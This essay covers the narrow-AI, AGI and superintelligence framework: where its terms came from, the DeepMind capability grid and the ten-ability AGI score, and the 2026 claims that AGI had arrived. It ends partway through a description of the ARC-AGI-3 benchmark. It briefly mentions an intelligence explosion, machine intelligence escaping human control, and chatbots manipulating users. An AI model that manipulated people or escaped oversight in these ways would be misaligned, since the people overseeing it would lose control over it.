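# From narrow AI to AGI to superintelligence: the three-stage frame in forecasting, and whether AI ethics neglects long-term risks

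## Where the three stages come from and what the terms mean

Writers often describe and forecast artificial intelligence using a three-stage frame: artificial narrow intelligence (narrow AI), artificial general intelligence (AGI), and superintelligence. A narrow AI system, such as a chess program, is competent at one task or a small set of related tasks. AGI matches people across most cognitive tasks, though definitions differ. Superintelligence greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. Many forecasts treat the stages as a sequence in which AI is narrow now, becomes general at some date, and then becomes superintelligent.

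The terms in the three-stage frame come from people who were arguing about different things over some fifty years, and nobody designed the frame as a whole. The idea of superintelligence is older than the term "AGI".

### From the ultraintelligent machine to AGI

The British mathematician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined such a machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He reasoned that because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Alan Turing had already voiced a similar worry in 1951, when he expected thinking machines to soon "outstrip our feeble powers", and Good made a first version of his argument in 1959, according to Luke Muehlhauser's timeline of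 early arguments, *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012).

Good barely discusses human-level machines in his 1965 paper. B. V. Bowden had remarked on British television in 1962 that building a machine only as intelligent as a person would be pointless, because people can produce human brains far more easily by having children. Good agreed that a machine of only ordinary ability would not be worth the cost, but he thought it fairly probable that anyone able to build one could build an ultraintelligent machine for twice as much. He therefore saw little reason to stop at human level, the middle stage of the later three-stage frame. He gave no calculation for the doubling, so it is a weak estimate.

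A second pair of terms, strong and weak AI, comes from the philosopher John Searle. In 1980 he distinguished weak AI, the view that computers are useful tools for studying the mind, from strong AI, the view that a suitably programmed computer really has a mind. Neither term refers to the range of tasks a machine can do. On Searle's view, a machine could do every job a person does and understand nothing. Later writers nevertheless used "strong AI" to mean broadly capable machines, so readers still have to work out which meaning a writer intends.

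The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in an argument about arms races. In *Nanotechnology and International Security*, Mark Gubrud (1997) warned that self-replicating factories and advanced AI could upset the stalemate created by nuclear weapons, because a rival who started building arms slightly earlier might gain a decisive lead. His definition, as reproduced in a Stack Exchange answer, covers AI systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", reason with general knowledge, and can do almost any job in industry or war that would otherwise need a human mind. It therefore includes both AGI and superintelligence, which the three-stage frame separates. The distinction did not matter to his argument, because an arsenal that runs without people is destabilising whether its software is as clever as its former operators or much cleverer.

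The term spread from a second, independent coinage. Ben Goertzel (2011), in *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, recalls that in about 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on broadly capable AI under the provisional title "Real AI", which he thought too controversial. He asked friends for alternatives, and Shane Legg, a former employee who later co-founded the AI laboratory DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel learned of Gubrud's paper only some years later. The obvious alternative was "strong AI", which the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil was using as the opposite of "narrow AI". Goertzel objected to it because Searle had already given the phrase another meaning, and because its natural antonym, "weak AI", seemed an odd name for a strong chess player like IBM's Deep Blue computer.

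Goertzel was not entirely happy with the replacement term either. He conceded that no real intelligence is totally general, because every system will be better at some kinds of problem than others, and that systems differ only in how general they are. He also distinguished how general a system's intelligence is from how much intelligence it has. Both remarks fit poorly with the later use of AGI as a threshold that a system either has or hasn't crossed.

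The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the standard definition of the last stage in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". This is looser than Good's definition, which required superiority in all intellectual activities, including designing machines. A system could in principle meet Bostrom's definition while being mediocre at AI research, so the definition alone does not imply an intelligence explosion. Writers also differ on whom the system must surpass. Good compared his machine with the cleverest individual, while Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) wrote of systems whose capabilities "far surpass those of biological humanity as a whole". That is a much higher bar, since humanity as a whole includes every laboratory and university.

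### The frame in present use

By the 2020s the vocabulary had travelled well outside computer science. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, write as post-growth economists, critics of the pursuit of GDP growth in rich countries. Their paper, which first appeared in February 2026, has a box for readers new to AI. It separates three "levels of capability": a narrow system performs a single narrow function at human level or better, a general one can learn and perform almost any intellectual task that a human can, and a superintelligent one surpasses people in virtually all domains and can potentially set its own goals. (The clause about goals concerns autonomy, which is a different thing from ability. Neither Good's definition nor Bostrom's contains it.)

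The box puts ChatGPT at the first level, alongside the voice assistants Siri and Alexa. O'Neill and colleagues attribute this placement to "most experts" but cite none who hold that view, and they add that some people think current models already exceed the level. In the next paragraph, they report scores for models of the same family on a framework covering ten cognitive domains. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% overall and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%, with strong results in reading and writing, mathematics and general knowledge, and poor ones in speed and long-term memory storage.

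These two paragraphs are inconsistent. A system that performs a single narrow function would score zero in nine of the ten domains, if it could be scored at all. ChatGPT does not meet the box's definition of narrow AI, and by the score in the same box it does not meet the definition of AGI either. It is placed in the first stage because it does not qualify for the second and the frame has no stage between them.

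ChatGPT has an uneven profile, often called "jagged", with abilities far above human level on some tasks and far below it on others. Computers have had uneven abilities from the start. Good noted in 1965 that a machine could already store more statements than the ten million he thought a person could learn at most in a lifetime, but could not recall the right one as easily as people do. In chess, he thought the machine was ahead in the speed and accuracy of routine calculation, while the human player was ahead in imagination.

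In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (September 2026), the science journalist George Musser treats generality and level of intelligence as two separate dimensions. A pocket calculator, for example, is superhuman but narrow. The first large language models, programs that learn to predict the next word of a text, were general even though they were barely articulate. The step from narrow AI to AGI is mainly an increase in generality, while the step from AGI to superintelligence is an increase in level. The three-stage frame puts both steps on one line and has no name for systems that are general but below human level, as the early language models were.

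### Four claims in one frame

Someone who uses the frame may be committed to any or all of four claims:

1. The stages are distinct kinds of system.
2. Any system belongs in one of them.
3. They arrive in order.
4. Each stage makes the next one likely.

People tend to accept or reject these as a package, but different evidence bears on each.

If the stages are distinct kinds, a system that acquired a few of the abilities narrow AI lacks should soon acquire the rest. If instead abilities reach human level one at a time over many years, "AGI" is a cutoff that someone has chosen on a continuum. The historian Michael Bess (2020), in *Plan B for Strong AI*, expected a "gradual, messy series of innovations" that would progressively blur the line between narrow AI and AGI, though he then writes of machines "crossing the threshold of AGI". A chosen cutoff can still be useful. The law sets an age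 of adulthood without assuming that people change on that birthday. But someone has to choose where the cutoff goes, and two forecasters who choose differently are not disagreeing about the future.

One could check fairly directly whether every system has a place in the scheme by giving informed people the same definitions and the same system and seeing whether they classify it the same way. If they disagreed, that would count against the claim. But much of the disagreement over language models seems to come from people using different definitions, which shows only that the term is loosely defined. Musser reports that Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford University announced the arrival of AGI in 2023, because the models of the time could do things that nobody had directly trained them to do. They were judging breadth, while people who classify the same models as narrow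 AI usually require human-level performance too. The mismatch in O'Neill's box is more damaging, because a product there can't be placed even with a single set of definitions.

The claim about order is partly true by definition. Any AI system that greatly exceeds people in virtually all domains also matches them in most, so superintelligent AI cannot come before AGI. The definitions don't settle whether there will be a recognisable period between the two when machines are about as able as people and no more. An uneven profile of abilities makes such a period doubtful. By the time a system reaches human level in its weakest domain, it may have been far beyond human level in the others for years, so under a strict definition of AGI the two stages would arrive close together. The best evidence would be whether the system's strong abilities level off near human level or keep improving as the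 last gaps close. There is no obvious reason for them to level off there. "The human level is an arbitrary point," as Goertzel told Musser. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence also covers any intellect, so biologically enhanced people could meet it without any AGI having existed.

The last claim makes the frame urgent. Muehlhauser and Salamon describe it as "a chain of events by which human-level AI leads, fairly rapidly," to systems far beyond humanity. Policy proposals already rely on it. In *Artificial General Intelligence Issues and Opportunities*, a submission to the United Nations from the Millennium Project, a futures-research network, Jerome Glenn says that the initial conditions for AGI will determine whether superintelligence benefits humanity, which makes sense only if AGI leads to superintelligence. The relevant evidence is how much AI systems contribute to AI research and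 whether each improvement makes the next one easier or harder to find.

The link from narrow AI to AGI gets far less argument, and past systems are evidence against the simple version, in which getting better at narrow tasks leads to generality. Calculators and chess programs improved for decades without becoming any broader. Language models are the apparent exception. According to Musser, Agüera y Arcas explains this by saying that next-word prediction is a special task, because doing it well requires considerable knowledge of the world. If that is right, training on one narrow task made breadth possible, but success at narrow tasks in general still predicts very little. Evidence of transfer, meaning how far training on one task improves performance on tasks outside it, would help in assessing this link.

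A person can hold one of these claims without the other. For example, someone can think the boundary of AGI is a matter of convention and still expect machines near it to speed up their own development. Bess presents these two views together, reporting the second as the belief of many experts. Someone can also think AGI is a well-defined target but expect nothing dramatic to follow from reaching it.

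### What stages do for a forecaster

Despite these difficulties, forecasters keep the stages because the arrival of each one is an event that can be dated. When the question is "by what year will there be an AGI?", forecasters can attach probabilities to years, surveys can pool the answers of people who reason in quite different ways, and anyone can see later who was wrong. Good thought it more probable than not that an ultraintelligent machine would exist within the twentieth century, and none did. He could not have been wrong if he had predicted only that machines would become much more capable.

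He made another forecast in the same paper that did not depend on stages. He wrote that large computers would surely reach a billion pulses per second by 1980. Commercial processors reached that rate around 2000, so he was about twenty years early. His forecast of the ultraintelligent machine cannot be scored this way, because it predicted an event and included no measure of partial progress, so we can say only that the machine did not come.

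Uneven growth makes this loss worse. If AGI requires human-level performance in every domain, a forecast of its date only gives the date when the last ability reaches that level. It leaves out all the other abilities, including those that may already have changed an industry or a battlefield. If AGI instead requires a certain average, systems with very different abilities can get the same score. For example, a hypothetical system that scores 100 in five domains and 14 in five others has the same average as one that scores 57 in all ten, but the first could replace some professions outright, while the second might replace none.

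The date may also be the wrong one for the purpose. Gubrud's fear of automated arms production depended on machines that could run factories and direct weapons, not on machines that could also comfort a child or write a decent novel. The date when machines match the full range of human abilities would therefore be too late for his purpose. Forecasting particular abilities separately avoids this problem, but it raises many smaller questions whose answers are hard to combine.

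### AI ethics and AI safety

The three-stage frame also influences a debate about what researchers ought to study. AI ethics is research on fairness, accountability, transparency and the social effects of AI, mostly of systems already in use. The philosopher Vincent Müller's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) surveys debates on topics including privacy, manipulation, opacity, bias and responsibility. Müller holds that a problem belongs to the field only if we do not readily know what the right thing to do is. He counts the question of whether killing with AI is ever permissible as such a problem, but not killing with AI in itself. AI safety is research on making AI systems reliable, aligned and controllable, including systems more capable than today's. Its best-known topic is the alignment problem, which O'Neill and colleagues describe as the challenge of ensuring that AI systems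 act in line with human intentions and values and do not cause harm.

The neglect claim is that ethics research on present systems does not look ahead to more capable ones. The distraction claim is that attention to long-term or existential risk draws attention and money away from present harms. Glenn makes a charge close to neglect when he writes that governments and international bodies have identified principles for narrow AI but given little attention to the initial conditions for AGI, though he is criticizing governments, not researchers. Both claims assume that work on present systems can be separated from work on future ones, but the two overlap. Müller's survey of ethics has a section on the singularity, the supposed point at which machine intelligence escapes human control, and a study of how chatbots manipulate their users concerns both a present harm and an ability that may grow.

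## Two schemes for measuring general intelligence

The three-stage frame has no place for a system like ChatGPT, which is too broad to be narrow AI and too weak at many things to be AGI. Two groups of researchers have tried to solve this problem by measuring systems' abilities. A team at Google DeepMind sorts systems on a grid of performance and generality. A larger group, with Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety as first author, gives each system a percentage score based on ten mental abilities drawn from human intelligence testing. Both schemes can describe a system that is general but below human level. Both also need a rule for turning uneven abilities into one label or number, and a different rule can reverse the conclusion about the same system.

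### Google DeepMind's grid

Morris, Sohl-dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI*, reviewed nine existing definitions, among them the Turing test, Searle's strong AI and the charter of the company OpenAI, which describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". They drew six principles from the review:

1. A definition should concern what a system can do and leave aside how it does it. Consciousness and humanlike understanding are therefore not requirements.
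2. It should cover both generality and performance. A model that can attempt mathematics but often gets it wrong has breadth without enough performance.
3. It should concern cognitive tasks, including metacognitive ones such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help. Physical abilities add to generality, but a system can be an AGI without them.
4. Showing that a system can do the tasks is enough. If AGI required deployment, a legal ban on using a system would stop it from being one.
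5. The test tasks should resemble things that people value in real life, even where those are harder to grade automatically.
6. The definition should mark stages along the way as well as the endpoint, as the standard levels of driving automation do for cars.

The grid has two columns, narrow and general, and six rows. The examples below come from the version of January 2024.

| Level | Standard | Narrow examples | General examples |
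|---|---|---|---|
| 0, No AI | none | calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the work |
| 1, Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU, a rule-based program of 1971 | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2, Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | none yet |
| 3, Expert | at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | none yet |
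| 4, Virtuoso | at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | none yet |
| 5, Superhuman | better than every person | Stockfish, AlphaFold | none yet (superintelligence) |

The chess engine Stockfish is at Level 5 in the narrow column, one level above Deep Blue, because no person can match it. AlphaFold is in the same cell because it predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from its amino acid sequence better than the world's top scientists. ChatGPT is in the general column. Morris and colleagues judged in September 2023 that it was competent at some tasks, such as short essays and simple code, but only at the emerging level for most, including mathematics and anything that depended on getting facts right, and they called it "Emerging AGI". That describes ChatGPT better than O'Neill's box, which put it in the same class as Siri and Alexa.

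Some disagreements about how to define AGI correspond to different levels on this grid. Morris and colleagues assign Level 1 to Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's claim that AGI had already arrived, Level 2 to Legg's own older definition, and Level 4 to OpenAI's standard of replacing labour. Two people can thus agree on where every system belongs on the grid and still disagree about whether AGI exists.

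Careful readers of the grid still disagree about where systems belong on it. The paper presenting the grid classifies language models overall as Emerging AGI, but also as Competent Narrow AI "for a subset of tasks". *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports the verdict on current systems as competent narrow AI and no level of genuine AGI, while Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, report it as Emerging AGI. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and benchmarks, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also object that the grid has only two values for generality, and they propose five levels based on the breadth of tasks an agent has mastered. The objection seems right, because the grid keeps the old boundary between narrow AI and AGI as the line between its two columns but doesn't specify how many tasks a system must master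 to cross it.

The percentiles are harder to reach than they look, because from Level 2 upwards Morris and colleagues compare a system only with adults who have the relevant skill. They would compare its English writing with that of people who are literate and fluent in English, and its specialised work with that of specialists. No individual is as good as the median surgeon at surgery, the median tax lawyer at tax law and the median translator at translation, so a Competent AGI would have to be broader than any person who has ever lived. The scale has no level above 5, so an engine that just beats the world champion and one that never loses are both Level 5. A system slightly better than everyone at most tasks would count as superintelligence, though Bostrom's definition requires it to exceed people greatly.

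### A separate scale for autonomy

Morris and colleagues rate autonomy on a separate scale, which describes how people and AI systems divide the work. At Level 0 a person does everything. At Level 1 the AI is a tool for minor sub-tasks, at Level 2 a consultant that contributes when someone calls on it, and at Level 3 an equal collaborator. At Level 4 the AI leads and a person gives guidance, and at Level 5 the AI is an agent that acts on its own. More capable systems "unlock" the higher levels, but nobody has to use them. The paper's table pairs full autonomy with Virtuoso AGI or superintelligence, and lists misalignment and concentration of power as its risks.

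*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) treats autonomy as a design decision and ties it less closely to capability. It defines five levels by the role of the user. Its running example keeps the model, tools and working environment fixed and varies only how much the developer lets the agent do without the user. On this view, a mediocre system can have full autonomy if someone grants it. The clause about goals in O'Neill's box belongs on a scale like this.

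### What "most" decides

A Competent AGI must reach the 50th percentile of skilled adults on "most cognitive tasks", and the higher levels work the same way with their own percentiles. A system gets the highest level whose percentile it reaches on a large enough share of tasks to count as "most".

A hypothetical system might perform at the 90th percentile on 60% of tasks and below the median on the other 40%, though never worse than an unskilled person. If "most" means more than half, the system is a Level 3 (Expert) AGI. If "most" means nine tenths, it fails even the Competent standard and is at Level 1, alongside the ChatGPT of 2023. No reading of "most" makes it Competent, the level that Morris and colleagues think best matches the usual idea of AGI, because none of its results fall between the 50th and 90th percentiles.

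They address this problem in a footnote, where they decline to fix the share of tasks a system must pass to reach a level. They expect it to be very high but probably short of 100%, since people are also uneven and still count as generally intelligent. Elsewhere in the same passage they are less strict, writing that a system that passes "the majority" of a future benchmark at some level can, for practical purposes, have that level. But they also write that finding several tasks that people can typically do and the system cannot is enough to deny it the level. The invented system passes the majority, but a tester could quickly find several such failures. Level 1 is the better reading because the footnote is their most direct statement on the matter, though a reader could defend Level 3 from the text.

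A Level 1 rating would also be misleading, because the invented system would outdo nine in ten skilled adults at more than half of the things people do, yet carry the same label as a chatbot that was unreliable at arithmetic. A regulator who saw only the label would learn almost nothing. Morris and colleagues recommend that a model's documentation set out its mixture of levels, which here is far more informative than the overall rating. They also point out that a system could be dangerous if it acquired strong chemical engineering skills before strong ethical reasoning. An overall level would not reveal that imbalance.

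The share also depends on how one counts tasks. Writing a legal brief, for example, can count as one task or thirty. Suppose a system passes six of the ten tasks in a benchmark. If the testers split each of the four failed tasks into three smaller ones, and the system fails all of those, it passes six of eighteen, or a third, and no longer has a majority. Without an agreed list of tasks, a percentage of "all cognitive tasks" has no fixed value.

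A pass mark also doesn't measure how badly the system fails. On the 40% of tasks where it falls below the median, the system could score at the 49th percentile or the 5th and still be rated Competent. The second scheme uses an average, which does reflect this difference.

### Ten abilities and a total

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. It takes its list of ten abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence. Psychologists built the model using factor analysis, a statistical method for finding groups of tests on which people's scores rise and fall together. Most major intelligence tests that clinicians give to individuals now follow the theory to some degree. Each ability counts for up to 10% of the total score, and a score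 of 100% means AGI.

| Ability | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | from recognising letters to composing text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | new problems that habit cannot solve | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | holding and changing information in mind | 2 | 4 |
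| Long-term memory storage | keeping new information from experience | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | recalling fluently, without making things up | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | perceiving, reasoning about and generating images | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | speech, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | doing simple tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

Ten points of the 30-point rise come from vision and hearing, where GPT-4 scored nothing because it could neither perceive nor produce images or sound. These gains reflect new ways of taking in and producing information as much as better thinking. Another 13 points come from mathematics and on-the-spot reasoning. Scores for memory storage, retrieval and speed did not change. Hendrycks and colleagues regard memory storage as perhaps the most significant bottleneck, because a system without it has to relearn its context in every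 interaction.

Within each ability, the points are divided among smaller tests, and some of the weights are odd. Planning, musical judgement and moving a mouse pointer quickly are worth one point each. Hendrycks and colleagues say they weighted the ten abilities equally to favour breadth, and that other weightings could be reasonable. Modest changes to the weights make little difference to the total. Leaving out speed and rescaling would give GPT-5 60%, and counting memory storage twice would give it 52%.

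### How averaging changes the verdict

Adding up the points and dividing by the maximum gives an arithmetic mean, and the choice of mean affects the result far more than the weights do. Suppose a system scores 90 on nine abilities and 0 on the tenth. Its arithmetic mean is 81, which would put it most of the way to AGI. Its geometric mean, the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, is 0 because one score is 0, which would mean the system had made no progress at all.

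Each mean is correct under a different assumption about how tasks use abilities. The arithmetic mean is correct if each task uses only one ability and all ten abilities are in equal demand. If each score is the chance of success on a task that uses that ability, the system then succeeds at 81% of tasks. Generality here means coverage, which the arithmetic mean measures exactly. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses a related idea when it treats progress as a rise in expected performance over a very broad set of tasks.

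Now suppose that every task needs all ten abilities in sequence, and that a failure at any step ruins the result. If the steps are independent, the chance of success is the product of the ten scores. The system with the zero never succeeds. A system with 81 on every ability has the same arithmetic mean but succeeds about 12% of the time. If generality means being able to complete a whole piece of work alone, the geometric mean ranks systems correctly.

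Actual work lies between these pictures. Translating a page takes little long-term memory, but organising a contractor to decorate a bathroom requires remembering things for weeks. Benjamin Todd's *Do we already have AGI?* gives the bathroom project as an example of what AI systems in 2026 still did worse than almost all people. Coverage is more useful for forecasting which tasks AI will take over, while forecasting when a system could replace a whole employee depends on the weakest ability that the job requires.

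Hendrycks and colleagues seem to hold both views. They add up the scores, but they also compare a mind to an engine whose power depends on its weakest parts, which is an argument against adding them up. In their discussion of limitations, they acknowledge that a system with a total of 90% but zero for memory storage would be severely limited by a form of amnesia. They therefore recommend publishing the whole profile and call the total convenient but potentially misleading.

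Switching to the geometric mean would not solve this. GPT-4 and GPT-5 would both score 0, which would hide two years of progress in mathematics, reasoning and hearing. The score would also depend heavily on small differences near zero. The table gives GPT-5 exactly 0% for memory storage, while the discussion puts current models "near 0%". If the true figure were 1% of the available points, the geometric mean of GPT-5's ten scores would jump from 0 to about 39, and at 10% it would be about 49. The arithmetic mean would barely move, reaching 58 at most. An uncertain grade on a single memory test shouldn't affect the score more than every other advance since 2023. The geometric mean is therefore a poor way to track progress, although it is a fair check on whether a system can work alone.

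Hendrycks and colleagues equate AGI with 100%, so the choice of mean doesn't affect which systems qualify, because no mean of ten scores reaches 100 unless each of them does. If someone lowers the threshold to 80, say, the system with nine 90s and a 0 becomes an AGI on the arithmetic mean. It is also a mistake to read 57% as the share of progress toward AGI already made. The last points may be harder to gain than the first, or may all arrive with one solution to the memory problem, and we can't tell which from the total.

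*The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) scores each family of abilities separately instead of averaging across them. A family's score is its worst result on any group of tests, and a system reaches a level only if every family clears its own threshold, so strength in one area cannot make up for weakness in another. But the paper also reserves the label "AGI" for systems that sustain their own improvement. That builds self-improvement into the definition of AGI, whereas people who expect an intelligence explosion are trying to show that it would be a consequence of AGI.

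Google DeepMind's grid would classify the system with nine high scores and a zero differently again, possibly as an Expert AGI. If its scores are percentiles and its ten abilities count as tasks, it reaches the 90th percentile on 90% of them, which may satisfy even a strict reading of "most". But if the zero is for memory storage, the system may not qualify for the grid's general column, which requires the ability to learn new skills. Morris and colleagues leave open whether some tasks should be compulsory. They put ChatGPT in the general column, so they presumably counted what a model picks up within one conversation as learning. Hendrycks and colleagues require learning that lasts, and they gave ChatGPT's successors a zero for it.

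### Do tests for people work on machines?

Human intelligence is the only clear case of general intelligence available to study, and psychologists have spent a century building tests for it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), an audit of AGI definitions, rates the approach of Hendrycks and colleagues highly on two counts: it uses these well-made tests, and it specifies precisely whom the machine must match.

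Intelligence tests are useful because people who do well on one kind of problem tend to do well on others, so an hour of puzzles predicts a good deal about how a person will cope with a new job. Factor analysis found this pattern in people, but a model with full marks for mathematics and none for storing a memory does not fit it, so its mathematics score is weaker evidence about its other abilities. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* cites the AI researcher François Chollet's argument that benchmarks measure skill, which a developer can produce with enough training data without producing any general capacity to reason.

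Hendrycks and colleagues partly answer this by advising graders to rephrase questions and try similar new ones, so that a model cannot pass by having seen the test. They also treat good results on a particular dataset as usually necessary for passing a task, but never sufficient. These precautions address memorised answers, but not whether the ten human categories are the right ones for a machine that really can do the mathematics. On that question, they cite findings that many abilities of AI systems correlate strongly with the computing power used to train them. The findings make it plausible that machine abilities have a common cause, but don't show that those abilities divide into the same ten groups.

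Speed is a clear case where a measure of human ability fits machines poorly. In people, it reflects something about the brain. In a language model, it also depends on the chips and the network connection, so a better data centre could raise the score of an unchanged model. For roughly this reason, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) leave speed out of their list of mental faculties in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a follow-up to the grid from Google DeepMind, and suggest measuring it separately. They think that some parts of human cognition will probably not matter in machines and that machines will probably have abilities people lack.

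The two groups disagree more seriously over workarounds. A model without lasting memory can still look up an old conversation in a file, or take a whole project's code into its context window, the text it can attend to at one time. Hendrycks and colleagues call these "capability contortions" that create an illusion of generality, and argue that they fail when a task takes days or weeks. Under the grid's first principle, a system has the ability even if it gets the right answer from its notes. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system with its built-in tools, and give the people in the comparison group the same tools. They concede that if a system can search the internet, a test of its memory for historical events becomes a test of searching.

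Testing the whole system is surely the right way to predict how AI products will affect jobs or security, because people will use the system with its tools attached. The score then measures the model and its tools together, so it can rise without any change to the model.

### Who sets the tasks

Morris and colleagues described a "living" benchmark to which testers would keep adding tasks, but did not propose an actual one, because they thought the work was too complex, and needed too much input from other organisations and disciplines, for one paper. They therefore placed systems on their grid using published descriptions and experience with the products. Google DeepMind was also rating its own products, including Gemini, AlphaGo and AlphaFold. The general column shows no sign of favouritism, since Gemini shares a cell with its rivals, but the company still had a conflict of interest because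 it has money at stake in what counts as "AGI".

Hendrycks and colleagues instead published task descriptions with examples, so that anyone can grade a system by hand using the best tests available. They accept that graders may reach different totals and leave readers to decide which grader to believe. Their examples are in English, and the knowledge section includes questions on the US president and the US civil rights movement, which they acknowledge is a limitation. They also concede that 100% represents someone who has mastered every area they test, which is more than a college degree implies. Many well-educated adults would therefore score below 100%, even though the standard is named after them. A blind historian, for example, would lose most of the points for visual processing, but that wouldn't show that she lacked general intelligence.

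According to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, one of the paper's 33 authors, helped write the definition but later argued from a different list of ten requirements, which he had set out in a bet. Forrester, a consultancy, argues for a lower bar and has its own definition to promote, so its account of Marcus, an opponent, deserves some caution.

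### Revisions since 2025

As of August 2026, the project page of Hendrycks and colleagues still lists the scores for GPT-4 and GPT-5, which are too old to settle disputes about 2026 models. Todd ran no tests, but he guesses that GPT-5.4, with software that lets it act as an agent, would do better than GPT-5, especially on memory. He doubts that it would reach 100% on every ability. He also doubts that 100% would be enough for AGI, since some missing abilities will be hard to test.

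The grid has changed more than the other scheme. Todd reports that a 2025 update of the paper still placed current systems at the emerging level and none at the competent level. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, January 2026) argued that developers should measure how uneven a model's abilities are and publish the profile.

Burnell and colleagues followed in March with a full procedure. They name ten faculties: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, executive functions (such as planning), problem solving, and social cognition. Testers would give the same tasks to a system and a large sample of people, using private questions and an outside auditor. They would then calculate the percentage of people the system outperforms on each faculty. The procedure produces ten percentiles, each with an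 estimate of its uncertainty, and doesn't combine them into a total score.

This version omits the word "most". Burnell and colleagues distinguish systems that fall below the human median on one or more faculties, systems above the median on all ten, and systems at the 99th percentile on all ten. They classify a system by its weakest faculty rather than its average, so a system with six faculties at the 90th percentile and four below the median falls in the first group, those with significant weaknesses. So does a system with nine strong faculties and a zero on the tenth. They write that lagging behind people on even one faculty would clearly show that a system cannot match the generality of human intelligence.

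They have also changed the comparison group, from adults with the relevant skill in the original grid to a sample representing all adults with at least an upper secondary education. The new group is easier to beat at any specialised task, so a system could exceed its median on all ten faculties and still fail to be a Competent AGI on the original grid. Few people would be above the median on all ten, though. If the faculties were independent, about one adult in a thousand would be. If scores follow a normal distribution and every pair of faculties has a correlation of 0.5, the proportion is one in eleven.

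Burnell and colleagues plot profiles of three hypothetical systems. They do not think existing benchmarks are good enough to profile a real system, because many of the best are public and models may have trained on them, and because the tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition have large gaps.

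## The 2026 claims that AGI has arrived, and the proposal to drop the term

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era." According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), he personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. Three days later Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". Neither man defined AGI, and neither used Google DeepMind's grid or the ten-ability score. If AGI is a distinct stage, informed people looking at the same model should be able to agree on whether it has reached that stage. They did not agree about Astra, and some researchers had already concluded that the term should be dropped.

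### Who said AGI had arrived

Brockman was vaguer elsewhere. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, he said that the model to cross most people's AGI threshold might be Astra, the model before it, or the one after it. According to Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, he also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" at the briefing. Three successive models could hardly all be candidates if a sharp boundary separated AGI from what came before. His remarks make more sense if people have set their thresholds at different points on a continuum and OpenAI's models are now passing them.

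Shortly before the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" and said that declaring its arrival would have no significance, according to Information Age, a magazine of the Australian Computer Society. He also said that AGI was "sort of" here, or at least close.

Huang's post, which Fox Business reproduces in full in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*, was largely about hardware, including the more than 100,000 Nvidia chips used to train Astra and the 400,000 due to come online next. TechSpot (2026) pointed out that Huang had already declared once in 2026 that AGI had arrived, citing the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw. Forrester reports that Gary Marcus, who helped write the ten-ability definition, replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions".

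Both executives had money at stake. Nvidia sells the chips, and Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales told Information Age that OpenAI needs to "achieve" AGI to keep raising money. Their financial interest doesn't make the claim false, but it is a reason to look for evidence elsewhere. Others have made similar claims. Early in 2026, *Nature* published *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, an essay by Chen, Belkin and colleagues, with a subtitle saying the evidence was clear. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus objected that such claims confuse high benchmark scores, which developers can often game, with flexibility in the real world.

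### What Astra did on the tests

A week after the launch, the AGI Society, which runs a conference and a journal on the subject, gathered the public evidence in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). The paper starts from the position that AGI has no generally accepted test. Researchers have proposed many, from Turing's imitation game to Steve Wozniak's coffee test, in which a machine has to make a cup of coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen, but nobody has run Astra on most of them.

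The most relevant result comes from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark made up of small turn-based games that the system being tested has not seen before. The system gets no instructions, so it has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things, then plan how to reach the goal. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, tested the games on about 500 members of the public, and people can solve all of them. The score depends on both whether a player finishes and how many actions it takes, so a system that finds the solution only after thousands of moves gets little credit.

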